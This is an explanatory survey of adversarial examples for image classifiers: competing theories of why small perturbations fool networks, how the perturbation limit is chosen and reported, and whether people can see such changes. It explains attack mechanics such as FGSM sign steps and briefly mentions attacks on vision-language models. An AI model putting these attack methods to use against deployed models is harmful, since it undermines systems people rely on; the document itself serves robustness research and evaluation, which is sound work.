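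Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a conclusion between these two positions by considering how the size of the weights depends on the number of inputs. Training usually starts from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs, which keeps the neuron's output at the same scale however many inputs it has. If the average weight size m shrinks like 1/√n, the effect of a sign step, εmn, grows like √n while the original score stays the same size, so vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of pixels. They proved this for newly initialised ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, and found that the arrangement of the layers made almost no difference.

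The two analyses differ over how the original score, w·x, grows with n. In Tanay and Griffin's case, the weights match the visible difference between the classes, so the pixels of an ordinary image push the score in a consistent direction and w·x grows in proportion to n. When the weights look random in relation to the image, the pixels' contributions to w·x mostly cancel, and only the effects of the attacker's changes add up. Larger images help the attacker to the extent that the weights look random in this way.

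Trained networks seem to keep much of that randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to up to 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries, which determines the sign step's predicted gain, grew linearly with √n. The theory predicts an eightfold increase for an image with 64 times as many values. Vulnerability also rose, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the networks rather than the photographs. Training against attacks reduced the effect, and strong enough training removed it.

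Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that the larger versions contained real detail. They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each one. Fooling the networks took less distortion as resolution rose.

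The rate varied a good deal between networks. For a ResNet-50 trained against attacks, fooling 90% of the seed pictures took a typical change of up to 4.0 grey levels per pixel at the lowest resolution and up to 1.7 at the highest, a reduction by a factor of 2.4. For an EfficientNet trained the same way, the figure fell from 6.6 to 1.2, a factor of 5.5. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 6.25. These attacks took many steps and had no max-norm limit, so the figures do not measure FGSM directly, but they support the view that larger images are easier to attack in practice.

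### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on the position of the classifier's boundary. Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, as if they lay on a thin sheet within it. The boundary has to cross the sheet between the classes, but no training data constrains it away from the sheet. If the boundary tilts so that it runs close to the sheet, a short step off the sheet in the right direction will cross it. A random step rarely goes in that direction, which is why noise does little harm.

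They worked this out in detail for linear classifiers, starting with the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an image with the average image of each class and chooses the closer one. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages. Tilting the boundary towards a direction in which images hardly vary leaves almost every label unchanged. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images. If the tilt is away from the line joining the class averages, it also reduces the distance from each average to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was, so the classifier becomes much easier to attack but stays almost as accurate.

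On this account, a small sign step works when the gradient points mainly along directions in which real images hardly vary. If the gradient points from one class average towards the other, the attacker needs a large, visible change. Tanay and Griffin saw this difference in the 2014 examples. The weights that separate threes from sevens look like an average three minus an average seven, and the attack on that classifier is easy to see. The perturbation added to the panda looks like noise and is invisible in the resulting image.

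The linear explanation's arithmetic for the step still applies to a tilted boundary, but the two accounts differ on whether linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. They found that a support vector machine's boundary moved towards the nearest-centroid boundary when they increased regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Kim, Seo and Jeon extended the idea to deep networks in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), where they conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

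### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues found that the perturbations contain information that helps with new images, so overfitting cannot be the only reason they work. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the size limit. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Some useful features are patterns that people don't notice and that an attacker can easily reverse.

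In their main experiment, they chose a class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the classes had been chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

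A stricter version of the experiment always replaced the label of each class with that of one particular other class, so a network that relied on the visible content of the training pictures would give wrong answers. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that really distinguish the classes.

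They also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with an accuracy of 85.4% on clean images and 21.85% under a multi-step attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. A network trained on the original images had an accuracy of 0% under the same attack.

A calculation shows how such features fit with the linear explanation. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image differs from a neutral image by an average of 1 grey level in cats, and by the same amount in the opposite direction in dogs, and that independent noise of 20 grey levels hides the difference. One value is almost useless as evidence, but all of them added up with the right signs give a signal of 3,072 against noise of about 1,109, which is enough to classify 99.7% of images correctly. A sign step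 of 2 grey levels reverses the average shift in every value, and accuracy falls to 0.3%. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, but the example shows how an informative pattern can also be easy to reverse.

The two accounts mainly answer different questions. The linear explanation describes how small changes combine, while the theory of Ilyas and colleagues explains why training produces weights that respond to them. Their theory predicts that a sign step adds faint but real evidence for the wrong class, and that the same step will often work on other networks that learned the same patterns. The two accounts disagree about the source of the vulnerability, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to the models' linear design and Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the data and to training for accuracy alone.

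Ilyas and colleagues used multi-step attacks limited by Euclidean length, so their experiments do not show how much of an FGSM perturbation consists of useful features. Some attacks do not rely on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples from which a new network can learn nothing useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights.

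### Is every image close to every class?

Other theories are based on geometry. Several theorems show that if images are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, nearly all of them must lie close to an error or a class boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether images are spread that widely by estimating the volume that each class in their collections occupies, at resolutions up to 96 pixels per side. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, so the images are far too concentrated for the theorems to apply. Attacks still became easier as resolution increased, and it is not yet known whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' design.

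In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the regions of image space that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise images and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. Then they measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10. For an ImageNet network, they varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528. If each class's region extends in almost every direction, every image is a short distance from every class.

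Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, about 250 for the most robust. The correlation is weaker evidence because the measured dimension may partly reflect how fragile the network is. The search began with random noise, which varies in every direction, and a fragile network needs only a tiny change to label noise as a cat. The resulting pictures would then keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise.

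The theory predicts that a short path exists, but not that one sign step will find it. It is compatible with the linear explanation, which offers a reason the path is short and a way to compute its direction.

### Interference between stored features

Other recent explanations concern the network's internal features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works well on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but each active feature slightly activates those that overlap with it. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their side effects on one target feature add up. In the linear explanation, small effects add up in the same way across pixels.

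In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the training data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to a single-step gradient attack, although vulnerability dipped where the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

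Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived what the attack should look like. Their small network had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its input. It was entirely linear and passed everything through a narrow middle layer. The perturbation that best turns class j into class k under a Euclidean limit is proportional to

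Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W contains the weights from the input to the middle layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to read out the two classes. Under a max-norm limit, the best step takes the signs of the same expression. Multi-step attacks found almost the same directions by themselves, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

When the middle layer had as many units as there were classes, the features no longer needed to overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, even though the network was as linear as before. Like Tanay and Griffin's black and white images, this result counts against the claim that linear behaviour is sufficient to produce adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement, in which linearity lets an attacker use the gradient and interference determines which directions are sensitive.

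How much superposition explains in a real classifier is less certain. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared an attack's effect on the classes it did not target with the effect predicted from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the final representation into 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 with 10 dimensions, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

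Gorton and Lewis compared FGSM with a multi-step attack on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activity into separate features, to count the active features in 100,000 images per condition. After the first layer, FGSM raised the average count from 36.0 to 46.2. In the last group of layers, FGSM raised it only from 126.0 to 128.1, while the multi-step attack raised it to 351.4. If these counts are a fair measure of interference, a single sign step exploits interference mainly in the early layers, and an attacker has to recompute the gradient to exploit it deeper in the network.

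## How is the size limit chosen?

FGSM works with any value of ε, and its derivation gives no reason to prefer one. Researchers have justified particular values by the precision of image files, what people can see, and the distance between images of different classes, but most use the values from earlier papers. These values are hard to compare because papers write them on several scales.

### Units

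A limit of 8 grey levels is 8/255, or 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. Some networks expect values from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so the same limit becomes 0.063. For ImageNet classifiers, normalisation usually means subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. The subtraction has no effect on the perturbation, but the division enlarges it:

normalised limit = grey levels / (255 × standard deviation)

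For 8 grey levels, this gives 8 / (255 × 0.225), or about 0.14.

| Grey levels | 0 to 1 scale | −1 to 1 scale | ImageNet normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.279 |

The number 0.031 appears twice in the table, once for 4 grey levels and once for 8. The usual standard deviations differ slightly between the colour channels (0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue), so an exact limit of 8 grey levels is 0.137 for red and 0.140 for green.

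Adding a perturbation of 0.031 to an ImageNet picture that is still normalised changes its pixel values by only about 1.8 grey levels instead of 8, so the researcher may overestimate the classifier's resistance to attack. *RoBIC*, a benchmark proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by measuring the change on the image itself. It calls measuring distortion on the array inside the model a mistake, because a real attacker has no access to that array.

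Even a single paper may mix scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and a limit of 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale of 0 to 255. On the 0 to 255 scale, the MNIST limit is 76.5, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit.

In the well-known panda example from their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues used a size limit of 0.007, which they meant as one grey level on GoogLeNet's own input scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 1.8 grey levels. A scale from −1 to 1 would roughly fit their description, since one grey level is then 0.0078.

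"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1, which isn't directly comparable with today's 0.031 because it applies to preprocessed images. Their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the limit was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Unprocessed CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, and a fifth of that is 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the preprocessing stretched every value by the same factor. Preprocessing that rescales each image separately, or mixes neighbouring pixels, has no single conversion factor.

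The norm matters as much as the scale. A common L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, a much larger number than the L∞ limit of 0.031, but an L2 perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values changes each one by only 2.3 grey levels.

### The precision of the file

Goodfellow and colleagues first based a limit on the precision of the image file. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so they argued that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to a perturbation if every entry is smaller than that. If the classes are well separated, a change that the sensor or file would discard should not alter the label.

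This argument sets a definite but very low limit. Rounding removes perturbations smaller than half a grey level, so they work only for an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the model. Limits of 4, 8 or 76 grey levels are far above this threshold.

The argument is weaker than it seems, even for tiny changes, because it applies to pixel values one at a time. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, shifts of 1 grey level together gave strong evidence of the class, and a classifier that ignored every difference of that size would lose this evidence.

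### Invisibility

The most common justification is that people won't notice the change. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images, and the main text of their paper gives no other reason for 0.3 or 8. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used the looser condition that the true label should stay the same. A plainly visible perturbation can meet this condition, as on MNIST, where people can read the digits through the noise.

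A limit on each pixel value is a poor test of whether people can see a change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, but a pixel on the border between black and white areas would change by 255 grey levels. The limit can also allow obvious changes, because among images at the same distance from an original, some look clearly different and others take a long time to tell apart from it. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they are searching for changes, so an experiment with human viewers can test a limit only for particular pictures and viewing conditions.

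### The nearly binary pixels of MNIST

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the digits being nearly pure black and white. They reasoned that a classifier should therefore cope with perturbations between −0.25 and +0.25. If a digit were purely black and white, such an attack would leave every ink pixel at 0.75 or above and every background pixel at 0.25 or below. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would then recover the digit exactly, so the attack would destroy no information.

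This is a good reason to allow large perturbations, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.25 specifically, since rounding works for any limit below 0.5. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3, and Inkawhich's tutorial tests limits up to the same value. The argument also doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate shades carry much of the content.

A limit above 0.5 makes the test meaningless for any kind of image, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this fact to criticise an earlier paper that had tested its models only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. No classifier can do better than guess when all the pictures are identical, so the attack must have been too weak.

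In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), researchers retrained the MNIST network at limits from 0.1 to 1.0 and had no success above 0.3. They found this understandable because distortion above 0.3 is clearly visible. But rounding would still recover a black-and-white digit at 0.4, so the failure at that size is due to the training method or the network, not a lack of information in the image.

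### The distance between classes

If ε is too large, the attacker could turn an image of one class into a real image of another, and no classifier could label both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far the usual limits are from that point. For each training image, they found the max-norm distance to the nearest image of a different class. If the smallest of these distances is more than 2ε, an attacker can't reach the same image from two images of different classes.

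They studied four image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. They shrank the Restricted ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Images | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, in grey levels | Limit used by Yang and colleagues, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
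| MNIST | 0.737 | 94 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27 | 8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 12 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23 | 1.3 |

All four limits are below half the distance, though the margin is small for SVHN. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. The larger limits in common use are also below half the distance. On MNIST, a limit of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels, which is below the maximum of 94.

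Yang and colleagues also proved that this much separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier picks the class containing the image nearest to the input, counting every possible image of each class and not only those in the training set. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a perturbation of size r or less, it is still at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so no other class becomes closer than the true one.

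Real networks can come close to this ideal, at least on a fixed set of images. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in a CIFAR-10 network's training data, it classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack at a limit of 0.031, or about 8 grey levels. Training on the test images does not produce a useful classifier, but the result shows that a limit of this size does not make the task impossible. In the same study, networks that were not trained on the test images reached about 50% at best.

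Class separation therefore gives only an upper bound for ε, and that bound is less informative than it appears. Yang and colleagues measured only the images in each collection, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs. The max norm also makes almost any two photographs look far apart, because one very different pixel is enough.

A control experiment in the same paper illustrates this last problem. The average CIFAR-10 training image was 0.479 away from its nearest neighbour of another class with the true labels, and 0.476 away when Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random. Most of the distance between classes is thus the distance between any two photographs, whatever they show. The true labels did affect the closest pair, which was 0.212 apart with true labels and 0.125 apart with random labels.

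Other researchers have found that the distance between classes only partly predicts how well a classifier will do. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would then give a stable but wrong answer. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST and found that robust accuracy generally rose with the distance between classes but could differ between versions with the same distance.

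### The cap of 16 grey levels

Kurakin and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 128 grey levels on ImageNet, then used at most 16 in the rest of their experiments because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and the attacks already cause many errors within that range. They kept the same maximum when they later trained ImageNet models on altered images.

The judgement about noise was made by eye and relies on the changes being invisible. The number of errors was a sensible consideration for the experiment, which tested whether altered pictures still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, and so needed plenty of successful attacks to begin with. It is a poor reason to choose 16 for comparing classifiers, because the fact that attacks succeed easily at a given size does not show that a classifier should withstand changes of that size.

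### Comparability with earlier work

Once many papers have used the same limit, results at a different limit are hard to compare with theirs. Croce and colleagues said they relied on limits established in the literature. The table lists the main ones.

| Images | Limit | Grey levels | Who used it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 64 | Goodfellow and colleagues | First tests of FGSM |
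| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues | Customary value; RobustBench has no MNIST ranking |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1, after preprocessing | No exact equivalent | Goodfellow and colleagues | First tests of FGSM |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues | Customary value; RobustBench limit, also for CIFAR-100 |
| ImageNet | 0.007, on GoogLeNet's scale | About 1 | Goodfellow and colleagues | The panda |
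| ImageNet | 16/255 | 16 | Kurakin and colleagues | Cap on their experiments |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | Croce and colleagues | RobustBench limit |

The ImageNet limit in RobustBench is half the CIFAR-10 limit. A plausible reason is that an ImageNet picture has about fifty times as many values for the attacker to change, so a smaller change to each can affect the classifier as much.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) still used 8/255 and 4/255 as reference points in *Adversarial Frontiers*, although they call the choice of a single ε arbitrary. A fixed value is very useful for comparison, and it allowed RobustBench to put more than 120 evaluations into common rankings.

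A ranking of classifiers at one limit may not hold at another. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results at only one limit. It showed that even a small change in ε can change the outcome of a comparison.

Scionis and colleagues tested this on 30 attack-resistant models. They used attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, which let them plot accuracy against ε. Under the max norm, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking as the limit varied. But they found only one pair whose order reversed above the customary limit, so most of the movement presumably happens at smaller limits.

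Some benchmarks avoid choosing a limit by summarising the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. *RoBIC* uses the distortion that halves a model's initial accuracy. Scionis and colleagues use the area under a model's curve, as a fraction of the area for an imaginary model that resists attack on each image as well as the best real model for that image. Both measures still require judgement. The area, for instance, counts accuracy at every size until the imaginary model fails completely, including sizes that may have no practical importance.

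*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a limit of 8/255 is unrealistically high for CIFAR-10. In its experiments, even simple detectors recognised nearly all the images altered by AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. This objection is fair if the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but an attacker who does can try to fool both the detector and the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already broken many detection methods.

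### Do real attackers keep to a limit?

All these values are limits for an attacker who is given a random image and may change each pixel value only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers about defences and asked what real attack they represent. They sorted attackers by what their input has to achieve and looked for an example of each kind.

| What the input must do | Example |
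|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | No compelling example found |
| Preserve the content of a given original | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or filmed from a television screen |
| Look like a genuine input | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
| Carry certain content | An advertisement in a spam image, which the spammer designs from scratch |
| Nothing in particular | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

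A per-pixel limit fits none of these examples. Viewers of the pirated match will accept a cropped picture, and the spammer has no original image to stay close to. In other cases a subtle change might help the attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't succeed with one can try an obvious change instead.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same test to the most popular example, an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down more easily than they can compute a perturbation, and knocking it down works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also blows signs over. It is therefore unclear whether a classifier that resists tiny perturbations is worth having if it reads ordinary signs less accurately.

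Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept much of this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. (Goodfellow is a co-author of both papers.) They call the model of an attacker with a per-pixel limit highly limited and say it doesn't perfectly match real threats. They defend it because a precise limit turns robustness into a claim that an experiment can refute. "This model resists small changes" is too vague to test, but an attack that lowers accuracy to 45% would refute the claim that "this model classifies 50% of these images correctly under any change of up to 8 grey levels per pixel".

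They also argue that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, although passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand one. The argument is convincing when the attacker can submit any image file, because that includes slightly altered files. It is less certain when the attacker controls only a physical object and a camera sets the final pixel values.

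The two papers disagree more about the purpose of the test than about the facts. Carlini and colleagues list reasons to study robustness besides security, such as measuring worst-case behaviour and comparing machines with people. For those purposes, it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would respect the limit. Gilmer and colleagues criticize papers that claim to make systems more secure, and the reply only partly answers that criticism. Resistance to small changes may be necessary for security, but it reduces accuracy and doesn't prevent easier attacks.

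*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) uses several kinds of distortion to cover more of what attackers can do, and sets a range of sizes for each. The distortions are visible at the larger sizes. Each range starts at the largest size at which a model trained against the distortion still performs about as well as an ordinary model does on unmodified images. It ends at the size at which the trained model's accuracy falls below 25% or people become confused. This rule works for distortions that have no natural unit, but the range depends on the models available at the time, so better training would shift it.

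### Choosing and reporting a value

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify their limit and to report how the attack's success varies with it. Together with the arguments above, their advice leads to a workable procedure:

1. State the purpose. To compare training methods on a standard collection, use the customary limit. To protect a real system, list what an attacker could change and test those changes directly. For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding rotations, shifts and common kinds of corruption.
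2. For a new collection, establish an upper bound. Remove duplicates and mislabelled images, measure the smallest distance between classes, and keep ε below half of it and below 0.5 in any case. Then show people some altered images and check that they still give the original labels.
3. Measure accuracy at many sizes, for example 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grey levels, and use a multi-step attack as well as FGSM. A larger limit should make the attack more successful, and at very large limits accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the attack is probably at fault.
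4. Count an image as misclassified if any tested step within the limit fools the model, because an attacker who may use 16 grey levels may also use 8. This matters for single-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the least likely class, Inception v3 got 27.2% of images right at 8 grey levels and 29.5% at 16.
5. Report the norm, the limit in grey levels and on the 0 to 1 scale, the image size and the clean accuracy.
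6. Check the units on the finished pictures. Save an altered image in a format that loses no data, such as PNG, load it again and subtract the original. The largest difference should equal the limit in grey levels. If the limit is 8 and the largest difference is 2, the program has probably added the perturbation after normalisation.

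## Can people see a perturbation that stays within the limit?

Whether people can see a perturbation depends on what they are asked to do. Papers often call a perturbation imperceptible without specifying which of three meanings applies: viewers can't tell the altered picture from the original when shown both, they see no sign of tampering when shown only the altered picture, or they notice the noise but still name the object correctly, as with MNIST digits attacked at a limit of 0.25.

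A picture can be an adversarial example even if people can see that it has been altered. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* calls the opposite belief a common misunderstanding, since the definition requires only that the model make a mistake. Whether an attacker also needs to hide the noise depends on who will look at the picture and what they can compare it with.

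### Why the max norm is a poor guide to visibility

The max norm doesn't measure how many pixel values change, where the changes are or what pattern they form, all of which affect what people see. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full amount, in smooth areas such as clear sky as much as in textured ones such as thick fur.

Texture hides noise, an effect that vision scientists call masking. Suppose pixel values typically vary by 2 grey levels within a patch of sky and by 40 within a patch of fur. FGSM at 8 grey levels adds noise of the same strength to both. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, the variation rises from 2 to about 8.2 grey levels in the sky, but only from 40 to 40.8 in the fur. The sky now looks grainy, while the fur looks almost unchanged. Brightness also matters, because adding 8 grey levels raises a dark pixel with a value of 16 by half, but a bright pixel with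 a value of 200 by only 4%.

Viewing distance changes how coarse the noise looks. People see patterns best when they have a few light and dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and they see finer patterns much less well. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) seated viewers about seven picture heights from images 299 pixels high. At that distance the picture spans about 8 degrees, and noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 18 cycles per degree, which is hard to see. Moving closer or enlarging the picture makes the noise look coarser and easier to notice. So a claim that people can't see a change of 8 grey levels is incomplete without the screen and the viewing distance.

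Researchers have rarely based their choice of norm on evidence about human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm such as L2 or the max norm. In a fifth of the 27, researchers assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception. In half, they followed earlier papers, and in the rest they gave no justification. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang) makes the same criticism of more recent work.

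### Noticing a change from the original

Sen and colleagues also measured how strong FGSM noise must be before people notice it. Participants saw a photograph and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference. They could go back to the original at any time. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the data of the 42 who passed all the attention checks.

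The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each photograph was 299 × 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. For each one, the researchers used one pattern from a single-step FGSM attack, one from a multi-step attack and eight artificial patterns. The artificial patterns moved each chosen colour value towards mid-grey by the same amount.

| Picture | Values changed | Median just-noticeable change, in grey levels |
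|---|---|---|
| Panda | All 268,203, in the FGSM pattern | 4 |
| Panda | All 268,203, each towards mid-grey | 9.5 |
| Panda | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 |
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 |
| Cat | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | A central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
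| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 |

(The FGSM figure is the median total change divided by the number of values.)

The max norm doesn't match human perception. If it did, the panda's thresholds would all be about the same, but they differ by a factor of 14. The first two rows show that no other pixel norm matches perception either. Both patterns change every value by a fixed amount, so at equal strength they have the same size in any pixel norm. Yet people noticed the FGSM pattern, which adds grain, at less than half the strength of the shift towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast evenly. Location also matters, since people noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than the same number of scattered changes. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues tested, the 3-norm (the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes) came closest to people's judgements. In that norm,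 the panda's thresholds differ by a factor of only about 3.

A threshold of 4 grey levels equals the usual RobustBench limit for ImageNet, so about half of these participants would have noticed the noise on the panda at that limit. However, the task made noticing easy, because the participants knew that a change was coming and switching between two versions in the same place makes a difference visible as flicker.

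Comparing two pictures side by side is harder. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face images and said which one had been altered, or that the two were the same. At a limit of 4 grey levels, they did no better than chance over 780 judgements. This doesn't contradict the result for the panda, because the task was different and so was the pattern of the noise, which came from an attack meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's face, not from FGSM.

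Fezza and colleagues looked for a better measure than a pixel norm. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people compared 360 attacked images with their originals and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The images were made by applying six attacks, each at five strengths, to 12 photographs. FGSM was the only single-step attack, and its perturbation sizes ranged from 0.002 to 0.4. On either of the usual pixel scales, the smallest size is at most about half a grey level and the largest is at least 51 grey levels.

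The ratings agreed closely with some established formulas for image quality. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, had a correlation of 0.936 with the ratings, and "most apparent distortion" (MAD) reached 0.977. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM did not match their participants' thresholds. The two results are compatible, because ranking images from almost perfect to badly damaged is much easier than predicting exactly when a change becomes visible. Sen and colleagues also included uniform changes in contrast, which look very different from the noise of an attack.

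### Spotting tampering without the original

A viewer who sees only the altered picture has to tell the perturbation apart from film grain, poor focus and compression. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and caught larger ones at what the researchers call a semi-consistent rate.

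The type of attack can affect visibility as much as the limit does. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images altered by four attacks on AI models that answer questions about pictures. None of the attacks was FGSM, and all had a limit of 16 grey levels. The researchers told the participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick out those 20, but all 40 were perturbed. The participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose 20 images, these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates.

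The same researchers also mixed 25 images from their own attack with 25 clean ones. Participants identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at 8. They wrongly flagged more of the clean images at the smaller limit, which suggests they were guessing more.

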